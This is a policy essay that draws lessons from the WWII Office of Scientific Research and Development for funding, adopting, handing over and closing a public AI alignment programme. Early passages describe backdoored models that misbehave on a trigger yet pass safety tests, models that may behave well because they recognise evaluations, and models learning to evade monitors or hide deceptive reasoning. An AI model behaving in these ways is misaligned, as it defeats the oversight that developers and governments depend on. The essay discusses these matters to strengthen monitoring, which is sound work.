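After researchers established in 1943 that the malaria drug atabrine was safe and effective, General Douglas MacArthur, who commanded Allied forces in the Southwest Pacific, all but ordered his troops to take it. Orders alone weren't enough for radar, because the services also had to train operators and change their tactics. But the Army and Navy wanted what OSRD was making, and their commanders could insist that people use it.

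Developers are under no such command, and a good alignment method may cost them money. A monitor that checks everything an AI agent does uses computing power, slows the product and sometimes blocks harmless work.

A developer may also adopt a method in good faith and find that it stops working. CNAS's *Off Target* (2026) describes an agent that researchers trained to reach a coin, which always lay at the right-hand end of the course. When they moved the coin, the agent still went to the right-hand end. In another experiment, Anthropic trained models to misbehave only in response to a particular trigger. The models passed standard safety tests, and further safety training did not remove the hidden behaviour.

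The UK AI Security Institute's own clean results have a similar limit. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) found no confirmed sabotage of safety research by four advanced models. After testing later models, the institute warned that they might have behaved well because they recognised the test, and that it had tried only a limited number of scenarios.

Even a model that behaves the same way in tests and in use can still fail unexpectedly, because it does far more work in use. A safeguard with a true failure rate of 0.3% will get through 1,000 independent trials without a failure about one time in twenty. A product that needed that safeguard a million times a day would have about 3,000 failures a day.

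### Four ways to get a method adopted

Placing researchers with developers is the closest equivalent to what worked for radar. An alignment fund could pay the inventor of a method to spend six months with a developer's engineers, after first bringing one of those engineers into the inventor's laboratory. AISI already has research partnerships with Google DeepMind and Microsoft, and has tested the monitors that AI companies use internally. The main limitation is that the developer has to be willing. The developer may also hire the researcher, as the services absorbed people from the Radiation Laboratory.

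Governments can set conditions when they buy AI systems. CNAS points to the US defence authorisation act for 2026, which requires the Pentagon to develop a standard framework for assessing AI models. Intelligence agencies must set testing standards for models before buying them, including commercial models for classified systems. CNAS also recommends buying from at least two independent developers, so that an agency can use one company's model to check another's.

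The government may not be a demanding customer, though. In its January 2026 strategy, the Pentagon judged that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". A badly designed condition could also make matters worse. If agencies reject any model whose written reasoning shows an intention to deceive, developers have a reason to train models to hide such reasoning.

Standards can reach many companies at once, but companies adopt voluntary ones unevenly. In May 2024 sixteen companies agreed to publish policies for managing severe risks from their models, and four more joined later. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted twelve that had published such a policy by December 2025. A published policy is also weak evidence that engineers use a particular method.

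Legal duties are the best way to reach a reluctant developer. California's Senate Bill 53, for example, requires the largest developers to publish a safety policy and follow it. But making a method compulsory too early can lock in mistakes. An order to use atabrine in early 1942 would have enforced the original dose, which was too low. A law on AI monitoring should therefore require developers to demonstrate that they can detect and stop harmful actions, but let them switch to better methods.

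| Route | Most useful for | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers placed with developers | New methods that engineers still need to adapt | The developer loses interest when the researcher leaves |
| Purchase conditions | Safeguards that government users need | The developer applies them only to the government's version |
| Standards | Methods that several developers have already used successfully | Companies comply on paper |
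| Legal duties | Minimum protection that some developers would otherwise skip | The rules stay the same after models learn to evade a method |

A funder controls only the first of these routes directly, so it should budget for placements when it awards the research grant. The records from a successful placement could then help buyers, standards bodies and legislators decide what to ask of everyone else.

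### Evidence that a method is in use and works

OSRD's anti-submarine researchers give a good example of measuring a method in use. In autumn 1941, two scientists advising NDRC estimated that only about one attack in twenty with ordinary depth charges would succeed, even with the best possible underwater detection. From March 1942, a group that included physicists, mathematicians and fourteen actuaries studied records of real searches and attacks. One of its findings led the services to change the depth at which air-dropped bombs exploded, which doubled the bombs' effective lethal range without requiring a new bomb.

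An alignment funder could look for similar gains. Suppose a funded monitor catches 90% of harmful actions in tests, which is probably the only figure a paper about it would report. A developer uses it on 40% of its agents' work, and staff act in time on half of the alerts. If harmful actions are spread evenly, the monitor prevents 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.5, or 18%, of them. Improving detection to 95% would raise this to only 19%, but using the monitor on all the work would raise it to 45%.

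The funder should therefore ask which models the monitor covers, whether that includes models the developer uses only internally, and how often staff override it. An outside tester could secretly add some harmless imitations of dangerous actions to the agents' normal work and count how many the developer catches. This test should be repeated with every major new model. To measure slowdown and false alarms, the developer could turn the monitor on for randomly chosen parts of its low-risk work and compare them with the rest.

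Developers might supply these figures in exchange for help. During the war, a National Research Council committee gave hospitals free penicillin in return for detailed case reports, and received reports on more than 10,000 patients. A fund could similarly offer developers free software and an engineer's time, on the condition that they report missed attacks as well as successes.

A fall in reported incidents would be weaker evidence. The monitor might be preventing harm, but models might also have become better at avoiding detection, or staff might have stopped reporting minor cases. The planted tests would help distinguish these explanations. If the developer stops using the method, the funder should find out why, because a monitor that costs too much needs different research from one that a new model has learned to evade.

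## Handing over and closing the programme

A public programme can also lose control of research that succeeds. OSRD gave up control of its atomic fission research, its largest scientific gamble, just as the work began to produce results.

### Fission goes to the Army

The handover took most of a year. The Army began funding OSRD's fission contracts in July 1942 and took over the last of the research on 1 May 1943. *The Counterproductive Management of Science in the Second World War* dates the transfer to the end of 1942, which is reasonable if it means the point by which the Army was mainly responsible. The Army's Manhattan Project took over the contracts, along with several of OSRD's staff. Gross and Sampat count nearly 50 contractors involved. General Groves then brought in industrial companies to run the production sites.

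Bush, Conant and Tolman stayed on as advisers until the first test explosion on 16 July 1945, which all three watched. Bush was more than an adviser. According to the National Academy of Sciences' *The Postwar Organization of Science*, he chaired the Manhattan Project's Military Policy Committee, with Conant as his alternate. In 1945 both men also sat on Secretary of War Henry Stimson's Interim Committee, which advised the president on the bomb and planned for its control after the war.

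Scientists below that level lost more, and most lost their influence over the research. Under OSRD, a committee of scientists had decided which methods of making bomb material to keep. Under the Army, Groves had the final word on the research and on what one laboratory could tell another. In June 1945 a group at the Chicago laboratory, led by the physicist James Franck, urged the government to demonstrate the bomb before using it on a city. They could send Stimson a report but had no part in the decision. They would probably have had little say under OSRD either, because in October 1941 Roosevelt had restricted policy on the bomb to six people, including himself, Bush and Conant.

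Civilians regained control of atomic energy through an Act of Congress. The first bill, in October 1945, closely followed a draft by Bush, Conant and Irvin Stewart. It proposed a part-time commission, which serving officers could sit on or run. Scientists from the atomic laboratories campaigned against the bill through a new federation that soon had almost 3,000 members. They backed a rival bill that kept the armed forces out of policy-making, and Truman signed an amended version of it in August 1946. The new Atomic Energy Commission made Carroll Wilson, who had compiled OSRD's "Bible", its general manager.

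Secrecy made it harder for Congress to get independent advice on these bills. Jewett offered the Academy's help to the Senate committee in charge, but the War Department was reluctant to release the secret data, so he withdrew the offer.

### Could alignment research go the same way?

The Army took over OSRD's atomic bomb work because it could build plants on a scale that OSRD could not, and could keep them secret. A security agency could take over a public alignment programme for similar reasons, if the programme needed a guarded data centre or discovered an easy way to remove models' safeguards. The NSA's wish to see new cryptographic findings first shows how quickly a security agency can become interested in civilian research.

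Transferring some of the work would be sensible. An intelligence agency, for example, is better placed than a university to study how a foreign state might steal a model. But most alignment research is useful only if developers and academics can read it and try to find mistakes. If a government moved the whole programme to protect a few dangerous results, it would lose much of the benefit of the other research.

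A name change is weak evidence that this has happened. Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, and the United States replaced its own safety institute with CAISI that June. Yet the British institute launched the Alignment Project five months after its name changed. A better sign would be a fall in the share of results the institute publishes, or a rule requiring outside researchers to hold security clearances for work that did not previously need them.

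A programme could also drift towards building stronger systems without a formal transfer. Researchers who wanted AI to follow people's wishes helped develop training from human feedback, which also made chatbots much more useful and easier to sell. A funder might start by paying to study large models, then train its own because developers restrict access, and then find that other departments want to use them. Each step could be reasonable, but the programme could still add to the problem it was meant to solve.

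The funder could guard against a takeover by requiring a separate written decision for each line of work that is transferred, so that one dangerous finding doesn't lead to the transfer of the whole programme. To detect drift, it could ask outside reviewers each year which projects had mainly made models safer and which had mainly made them more capable. Some projects will do both, and the funder can usually leave those to developers, though it needn't reject them all.

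### Why Bush wanted OSRD to end

Bush sent Roosevelt a plan for closing OSRD in August 1944, a year before the war ended. In a letter that November, Roosevelt called the agency a "unique experiment" and asked how its methods could serve the country in peacetime. Gross and Sampat, following Daniel Kevles, report that Bush and other advisers drafted the letter, partly to counter Senator Kilgore's plans for science. The letter is therefore poor evidence of what Roosevelt himself wanted, although the National Academy of Sciences reads it as showing that he was reluctant to let OSRD go.

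In June 1945 Truman asked Bush to keep OSRD going until Congress created a permanent agency for military research. Bush refused, replying that war agencies should not continue into peacetime and that he had promised Roosevelt and the congressional appropriations committee that OSRD would end. The scientists in OSRD's senior posts had also volunteered for the war only, mostly without pay.

Bush gave most weight to the laws on conflicts of interest. Some were very old and, read strictly, would have practically barred a government agency that placed contracts from using unpaid outside experts. OSRD had depended on such experts, including presidents of universities that held its contracts. Bush was in effect admitting that part of what made the agency fast would be hard to defend in peacetime. A modern emergency programme that relaxes its conflict-of-interest rules should therefore set a date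 for restoring them, even if the programme itself continues.

Bush also planned a permanent foundation, and a surviving OSRD would have competed with it. His report proposing the foundation reached Truman three weeks later. His reasons for closing OSRD were good, but it was a mistake to close it before anything could replace it.

### A successor without money

The armed services had tried to arrange a replacement. In September 1944 a committee of officers and civilians recommended an independent Research Board for National Security. The committee expected Congress to be slow, so it proposed a temporary board inside the National Academy of Sciences. By February 1945 Karl Compton chaired the temporary board's executive committee, and the Army and Navy soon sent the board projects. The board estimated that its first programme would cost $17 million.

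Harold Smith, the director of the Bureau of the Budget, objected that the Academy was a private body and that nobody in government would control the board. On 31 March 1945 Roosevelt barred the services from funding the board, so OSRD and the Carnegie Institution had to pay to set it up. Truman upheld the ban, insisting that control of military research stay inside the government.

Bush still preferred a temporary board at the Academy. He wrote that if Truman would not allow it, there should be no civilian programme of military research for a while, and the services should do the work themselves. Truman accepted this. The board survived on paper as an advisory body until December 1945, when the Comptroller General ruled that officers could not sit on it. The services disbanded it the following March.

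Smith's objection was serious, because the board would have spent public money on weapons without answering to any elected official. But the services needed the Budget Bureau's agreement anyway, so they could have learned of it before they announced the board.

### Where the work went

With no single successor, OSRD's research went to whoever would take it.

| Work | Where it went |
|---|---|
| Medical research | 23 contracts to the Army's Surgeon General and 42 to the Public Health Service, in January 1946 |
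| Proximity fuze laboratory at Johns Hopkins | A Navy contract |
| Analysis of military operations | Separate groups for the Army, Navy and Air Force |
| Underwater warfare | A National Research Council committee set up with the Navy |
| Insect and rodent control | A committee of the Academy and its Research Council |
| Atomic fission | The Army in 1943, then the Atomic Energy Commission |

The Office of Naval Research, which Congress created in August 1946, filled most of the gap in university science. Its contracts let researchers start their own basic projects, publish their findings and keep teaching. As OSRD wound down, Time reported that the Navy had already signed contracts worth $600,000 with MIT and $350,000 with the University of Chicago, and that scientists feared they had a new boss. Many of them probably had less to fear than they thought, because the Navy's terms were generous.

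OSRD took much longer to close than its research did. In November 1947 its last 14 staff still had to settle the 260 contracts with patent problems. The following month the president signed an order, *Terminating the Office of Scientific Research and Development* (Truman, 1947), that abolished the agency at the end of the year. All of its staff, property, contracts, records and funds went to the National Military Establishment, the forerunner of the Department of Defense. The armed forces therefore had to finish closing the affairs of an agency that Bush had founded so that civilians could run military research.

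OSRD's papers survived, and the National Archives' *Guide to Federal Records* lists its files on invention disclosures, with a register, and its correspondence on patents. OSRD required contractors to keep their records for five years after the final settlement or the end of hostilities. Without those record-keeping rules, economists could hardly have traced what the research led to.

### Two plans for a foundation

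Bush's report of July 1945, *Science, the Endless Frontier*, proposed one civilian foundation for basic, medical and military research. Harley Kilgore, a Democratic senator from West Virginia who had been working on science legislation since 1942, also wanted a foundation. His first bill would have let the government draft scientists and take over laboratories for the war. It won support from scientists who felt OSRD had overlooked them, but the American Association for the Advancement of Science called the idea regimentation. By 1945 Kilgore had dropped conscription, and he and Bush agreed on large federal budgets for research and scholarships.

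| | Bush's plan | Kilgore's plan |
|---|---|---|
| Who would choose the director | A board of nine civilians from outside government, picked by the president | The president |
| Role of the board | To govern the foundation | To advise the director, with cabinet members taking part |
| Inventions made with public money | Terms open to negotiation, much as at OSRD | Public access required |
| Spread of money | To the best research, wherever it was | In a later version, a share for land-grant colleges and other tax-supported universities |

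The main dispute was over who should control the foundation's director. Bush wanted scientists to govern the foundation because he expected politicians to interfere with research, and he thought an agency that used research should never control it. Kilgore and Truman regarded science as a national resource and thought whoever spent public money on it should answer to the president.

Congress came close to a compromise in 1946. In July the Senate passed a joint bill that would have moved OSRD and its committees into the new foundation, under a director who answered to the president. But in May a congressman had introduced a bill much closer to Bush's original plan, and Bush told the House it was better than any other he had seen. The Senate's bill died in a House committee.

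The scientists were less united than Bush's stand suggests. In February 1947 representatives of nearly seventy scientific societies voted on how to run a foundation, and 63% wanted the president to appoint the director. Congress nevertheless passed a bill that left the choice to a part-time board, and Truman pocket-vetoed it in August. The bill would have given the foundation OSRD's remaining contracts and unspent funds, which instead went to the military less than five months after the veto.

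Congress created the National Science Foundation in 1950 with a director appointed by the president, a condition that Bush's side had resisted for years and now had to accept. By then the Atomic Energy Commission had taken over nuclear research, the National Institutes of Health most medical research, and the armed services weapons research. Gross and Sampat note that these "mission" agencies, which fund research for their own purposes, went on to dominate federal funding. The National Academy of Sciences concludes that the 1947 veto left the military in charge of research grants by default.

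Neither plan would suit alignment without changes. A board of independent scientists is a weaker safeguard when many leading scientists in the field have worked for developers or hope to. A director whom a minister can dismiss at will might hesitate to publish a finding that embarrassed the government. A better arrangement might let a minister appoint the director and set the budget, but prevent anyone outside the programme from changing a result or cancelling a grant because of what the research found.

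### What Owens blames on the contract

Larry Owens thinks the trouble began before the fight over the foundation. *The Counterproductive Management of Science in the Second World War* traces it to what historians call associationalism, the government's reliance in the more conservative 1920s on private organisations and their leaders to do public work. Owens argues that the contracts that made OSRD fast also encouraged more and more uncontrolled arrangements between public and private bodies, and that civilian oversight failed as a result.

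A laboratory can keep its building, staff and subject when a new funder takes over its contract. But the committees that judged the work for OSRD did not move with the contract, and the new funder could ask for whatever it liked. The Army and Navy had also been paying for much of OSRD's research. By Stewart's figures, about two-fifths of the agency's money in 1944–45 came from other departments, mostly those two, so after the war they could pay the contractors directly.

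But the contract probably wasn't enough to cause the failure on its own. If the 1946 compromise had become law, a civilian foundation would have inherited OSRD's committees and could have reviewed at least some of the same laboratories. The Cold War would still have brought a lot of military money, so oversight might have failed later. Owens's argument is most convincing as a warning that contracts are easier to hand over to a successor than oversight is.

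### Patents and jobs up to 1970

The best evidence on the other side is economic. Gross and Sampat (2023) argue in *America, Jump-Started* that OSRD's spending helped create technology clusters across the country, with effects lasting until at least the 1970s. The numbers here come from the September 2022 revision of the working paper version (Gross and Sampat, 2020).

They collected every OSRD contract from the archives, with the inventions, patents and articles that each produced, and matched them to the full record of US patents. At the height of the war, the government funded the research behind nearly one in eight US patents. Their main unit of analysis is a cluster, or one type of technology in one county, such as electronics in Middlesex County, Massachusetts. They calculated the share of each cluster's 1940s patents that came from OSRD research, then compared patenting before and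 after the war in clusters with high and low shares, from 1930 to 1970.

Clusters with the most OSRD research and clusters with none had followed similar patenting trends before the war. By 1970 those with the most were producing 40% to 50% more patents a year than those with none. Doubling a cluster's OSRD share was associated with 20% more patenting by 1960 and 30% more by 1970, relative to pre-war levels. Middlesex, where contractors did much of the radar research, is an extreme case. Its electronics patenting rose almost thirtyfold during the war, then fell nearly to its pre-war level, and by 1960 was ten times that level.

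Gross and Sampat also examined why the growth lasted. The most likely explanation is agglomeration, in which firms and inventors gain from being near others in the same field. New companies started in these counties, others moved in, and employment grew in the related industries. Later federal research money helped, but the growth did not depend on it. Inventions that built directly on OSRD's did not explain why the growth lasted, nor did patents by the firms and inventors who had taken part.

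Gross and Sampat also compared American patenting with foreign patenting in the same fields. Suppose American patenting in a heavily funded field triples while foreign patenting doubles, so that American patenting grows by 50% more. If the two grow equally fast in fields that OSRD barely funded, a general American advantage can't explain the extra 50%. Using this kind of comparison, they found that by 1970 American patenting had grown over 50% more than foreign patenting in the quarter of fields with the most OSRD involvement.

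### What patents and jobs leave out

These effects are large, and the similar trends before the war make it less likely that OSRD merely picked places that were already growing faster. The evidence doesn't entirely rule out other causes. The armed services bought billions of dollars' worth of radar, so factory orders may account for some of the growth in electronics. The Allies' postwar restrictions on German research in some of the same fields, including radar, also weaken the foreign comparison.

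Patents are a poor measure of some of OSRD's most valuable work. Medical researchers generally opposed patenting publicly funded inventions, and better instructions for taking atabrine would not have produced a patent. A patent count also can't show whether radar deserved more money than rockets, or whether another use of the same scientists would have won the war sooner. Job gains in one county don't show how many jobs the country gained, because some firms moved there from elsewhere. Gross and Sampat find that the clusters widened regional differences in invention.

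Their findings don't refute Owens, whose argument is about who controlled research rather than how much was done. The two accounts may describe some of the same events. New firms and laboratories grew up around OSRD's contractors without a central plan, which was good for patenting but would have made them harder for any civilian body to oversee.

Economic growth could be a misleading sign that an alignment programme has succeeded. If a public laboratory attracted dozens of AI start-ups to its city, patents and employment would rise, but the start-ups might mostly be making models more powerful. A review of the programme should record these economic benefits separately and not let them offset a failure to improve safety.

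### When to review and when to stop

OSRD had a natural end in the victory over Germany and Japan, but alignment research has no equivalent, so a programme needs a fixed end date. Five years would be long enough for a doctoral student to finish. The review should begin at least two years before the end, because Bush gave a year's notice and that was not enough. The reviewers should not hold grants from the programme. They should ask which results developers or governments have used, who else would now fund the work, and whether they would create the same programme today.

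Renewal should require a positive decision, or the programme may continue simply because it employs people. But a deadlocked legislature shouldn't be able to end every project at once. If the end date arrives without a decision, the programme could stop making new awards and let existing ones finish. With two-year grants awarded at an even rate, half the projects would still be running a year later and none after two years. A two-year wind-down would have covered less than half of the gap between OSRD's last wartime research and the National Science Foundation, so the programme would still need a successor.

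### Choosing the successor early

The Research Board for National Security had distinguished members and a list of projects, but no money. A funder should therefore not consider a successor ready until it has legal authority to make awards and a first-year budget. The outgoing programme and its successor should also work together for several months before the handover, so that the new staff learn why their predecessors rejected some projects and funded others.

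One body need not take everything. OSRD's medical contracts fitted fairly well into the Public Health Service, and the problem was the work that had no obvious civilian home. For an alignment programme, the division might look like this:

| What the programme leaves | Who could take it | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Basic research | A national science funder | Researchers can still publish and change direction |
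| Regular tests of new models | A government institute such as AISI or CAISI | Developers agree in advance that their access terms will carry over |
| A finding too dangerous to publish | A defensive security agency | Only that finding moves, and an outside panel reviews its secrecy |
| Unsettled patents and payments | A small closing team with its own budget | A deadline for each dispute, then an arbitrator |

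The body that takes over the grants should also keep the rules attached to them. If a researcher had the right to publish under the old programme, a transfer to a security agency shouldn't remove that right without her consent. She should also be free to leave and take her unclassified work with her.

### Keeping data and test sets

Truman's order could send all of OSRD's records to one place because most were paper and an old radar report does little harm in an archive. The questions in an unpublished test for AI models, however, have to stay private, but if the programme deletes them, nobody can check whether a new model behaves better than an old one on the same test.

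The programme should name a custodian before it starts collecting such data. A government institute could hold the main copy and an allied institute a second, with a record of everyone who opens either. The custodian shouldn't develop models, and donors to the programme should get no special access. Confidential material from developers needs its own terms, because a company may have agreed to share training records with one agency but not with its successor. When the programme ends, it should keep its conclusions but return or destroy that material unless the developer agrees to a transfer.

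The archive should also include failed experiments. A team in 2032 may want to know why a monitoring method didn't work in 2027, and by then the person who tried it may have joined an AI developer. Researchers should deposit their code and notes when each grant ends, because a closing office with 14 staff could not collect them from hundreds of people.

### Looking after staff and students

Many of OSRD's senior people could return to universities that had kept their posts open, but young alignment researchers often have no post to return to. If public money stops suddenly, AI developers will be best able to hire them, and within a few months a government could lose the independent expertise it had spent five years building.

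The programme could reduce that loss by giving staff at least a year's notice and paying universities to keep some of them on while they apply for other grants. When the funder admits students, it should set aside enough money to support them all until they finish, because a programme that is about to close has little power to secure more. Sixty students costing £40,000 each a year, with an average of two years left, would need £4.8 million, or about 18% of the Alignment Project's £27 million.

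A successor can also start training people before it is fully organised. In 1947, while the Atomic Energy Commission was still hiring its own staff, it set up a $1 million fellowship scheme through the National Research Council, and the first fellows were ready for the 1948–49 academic year.
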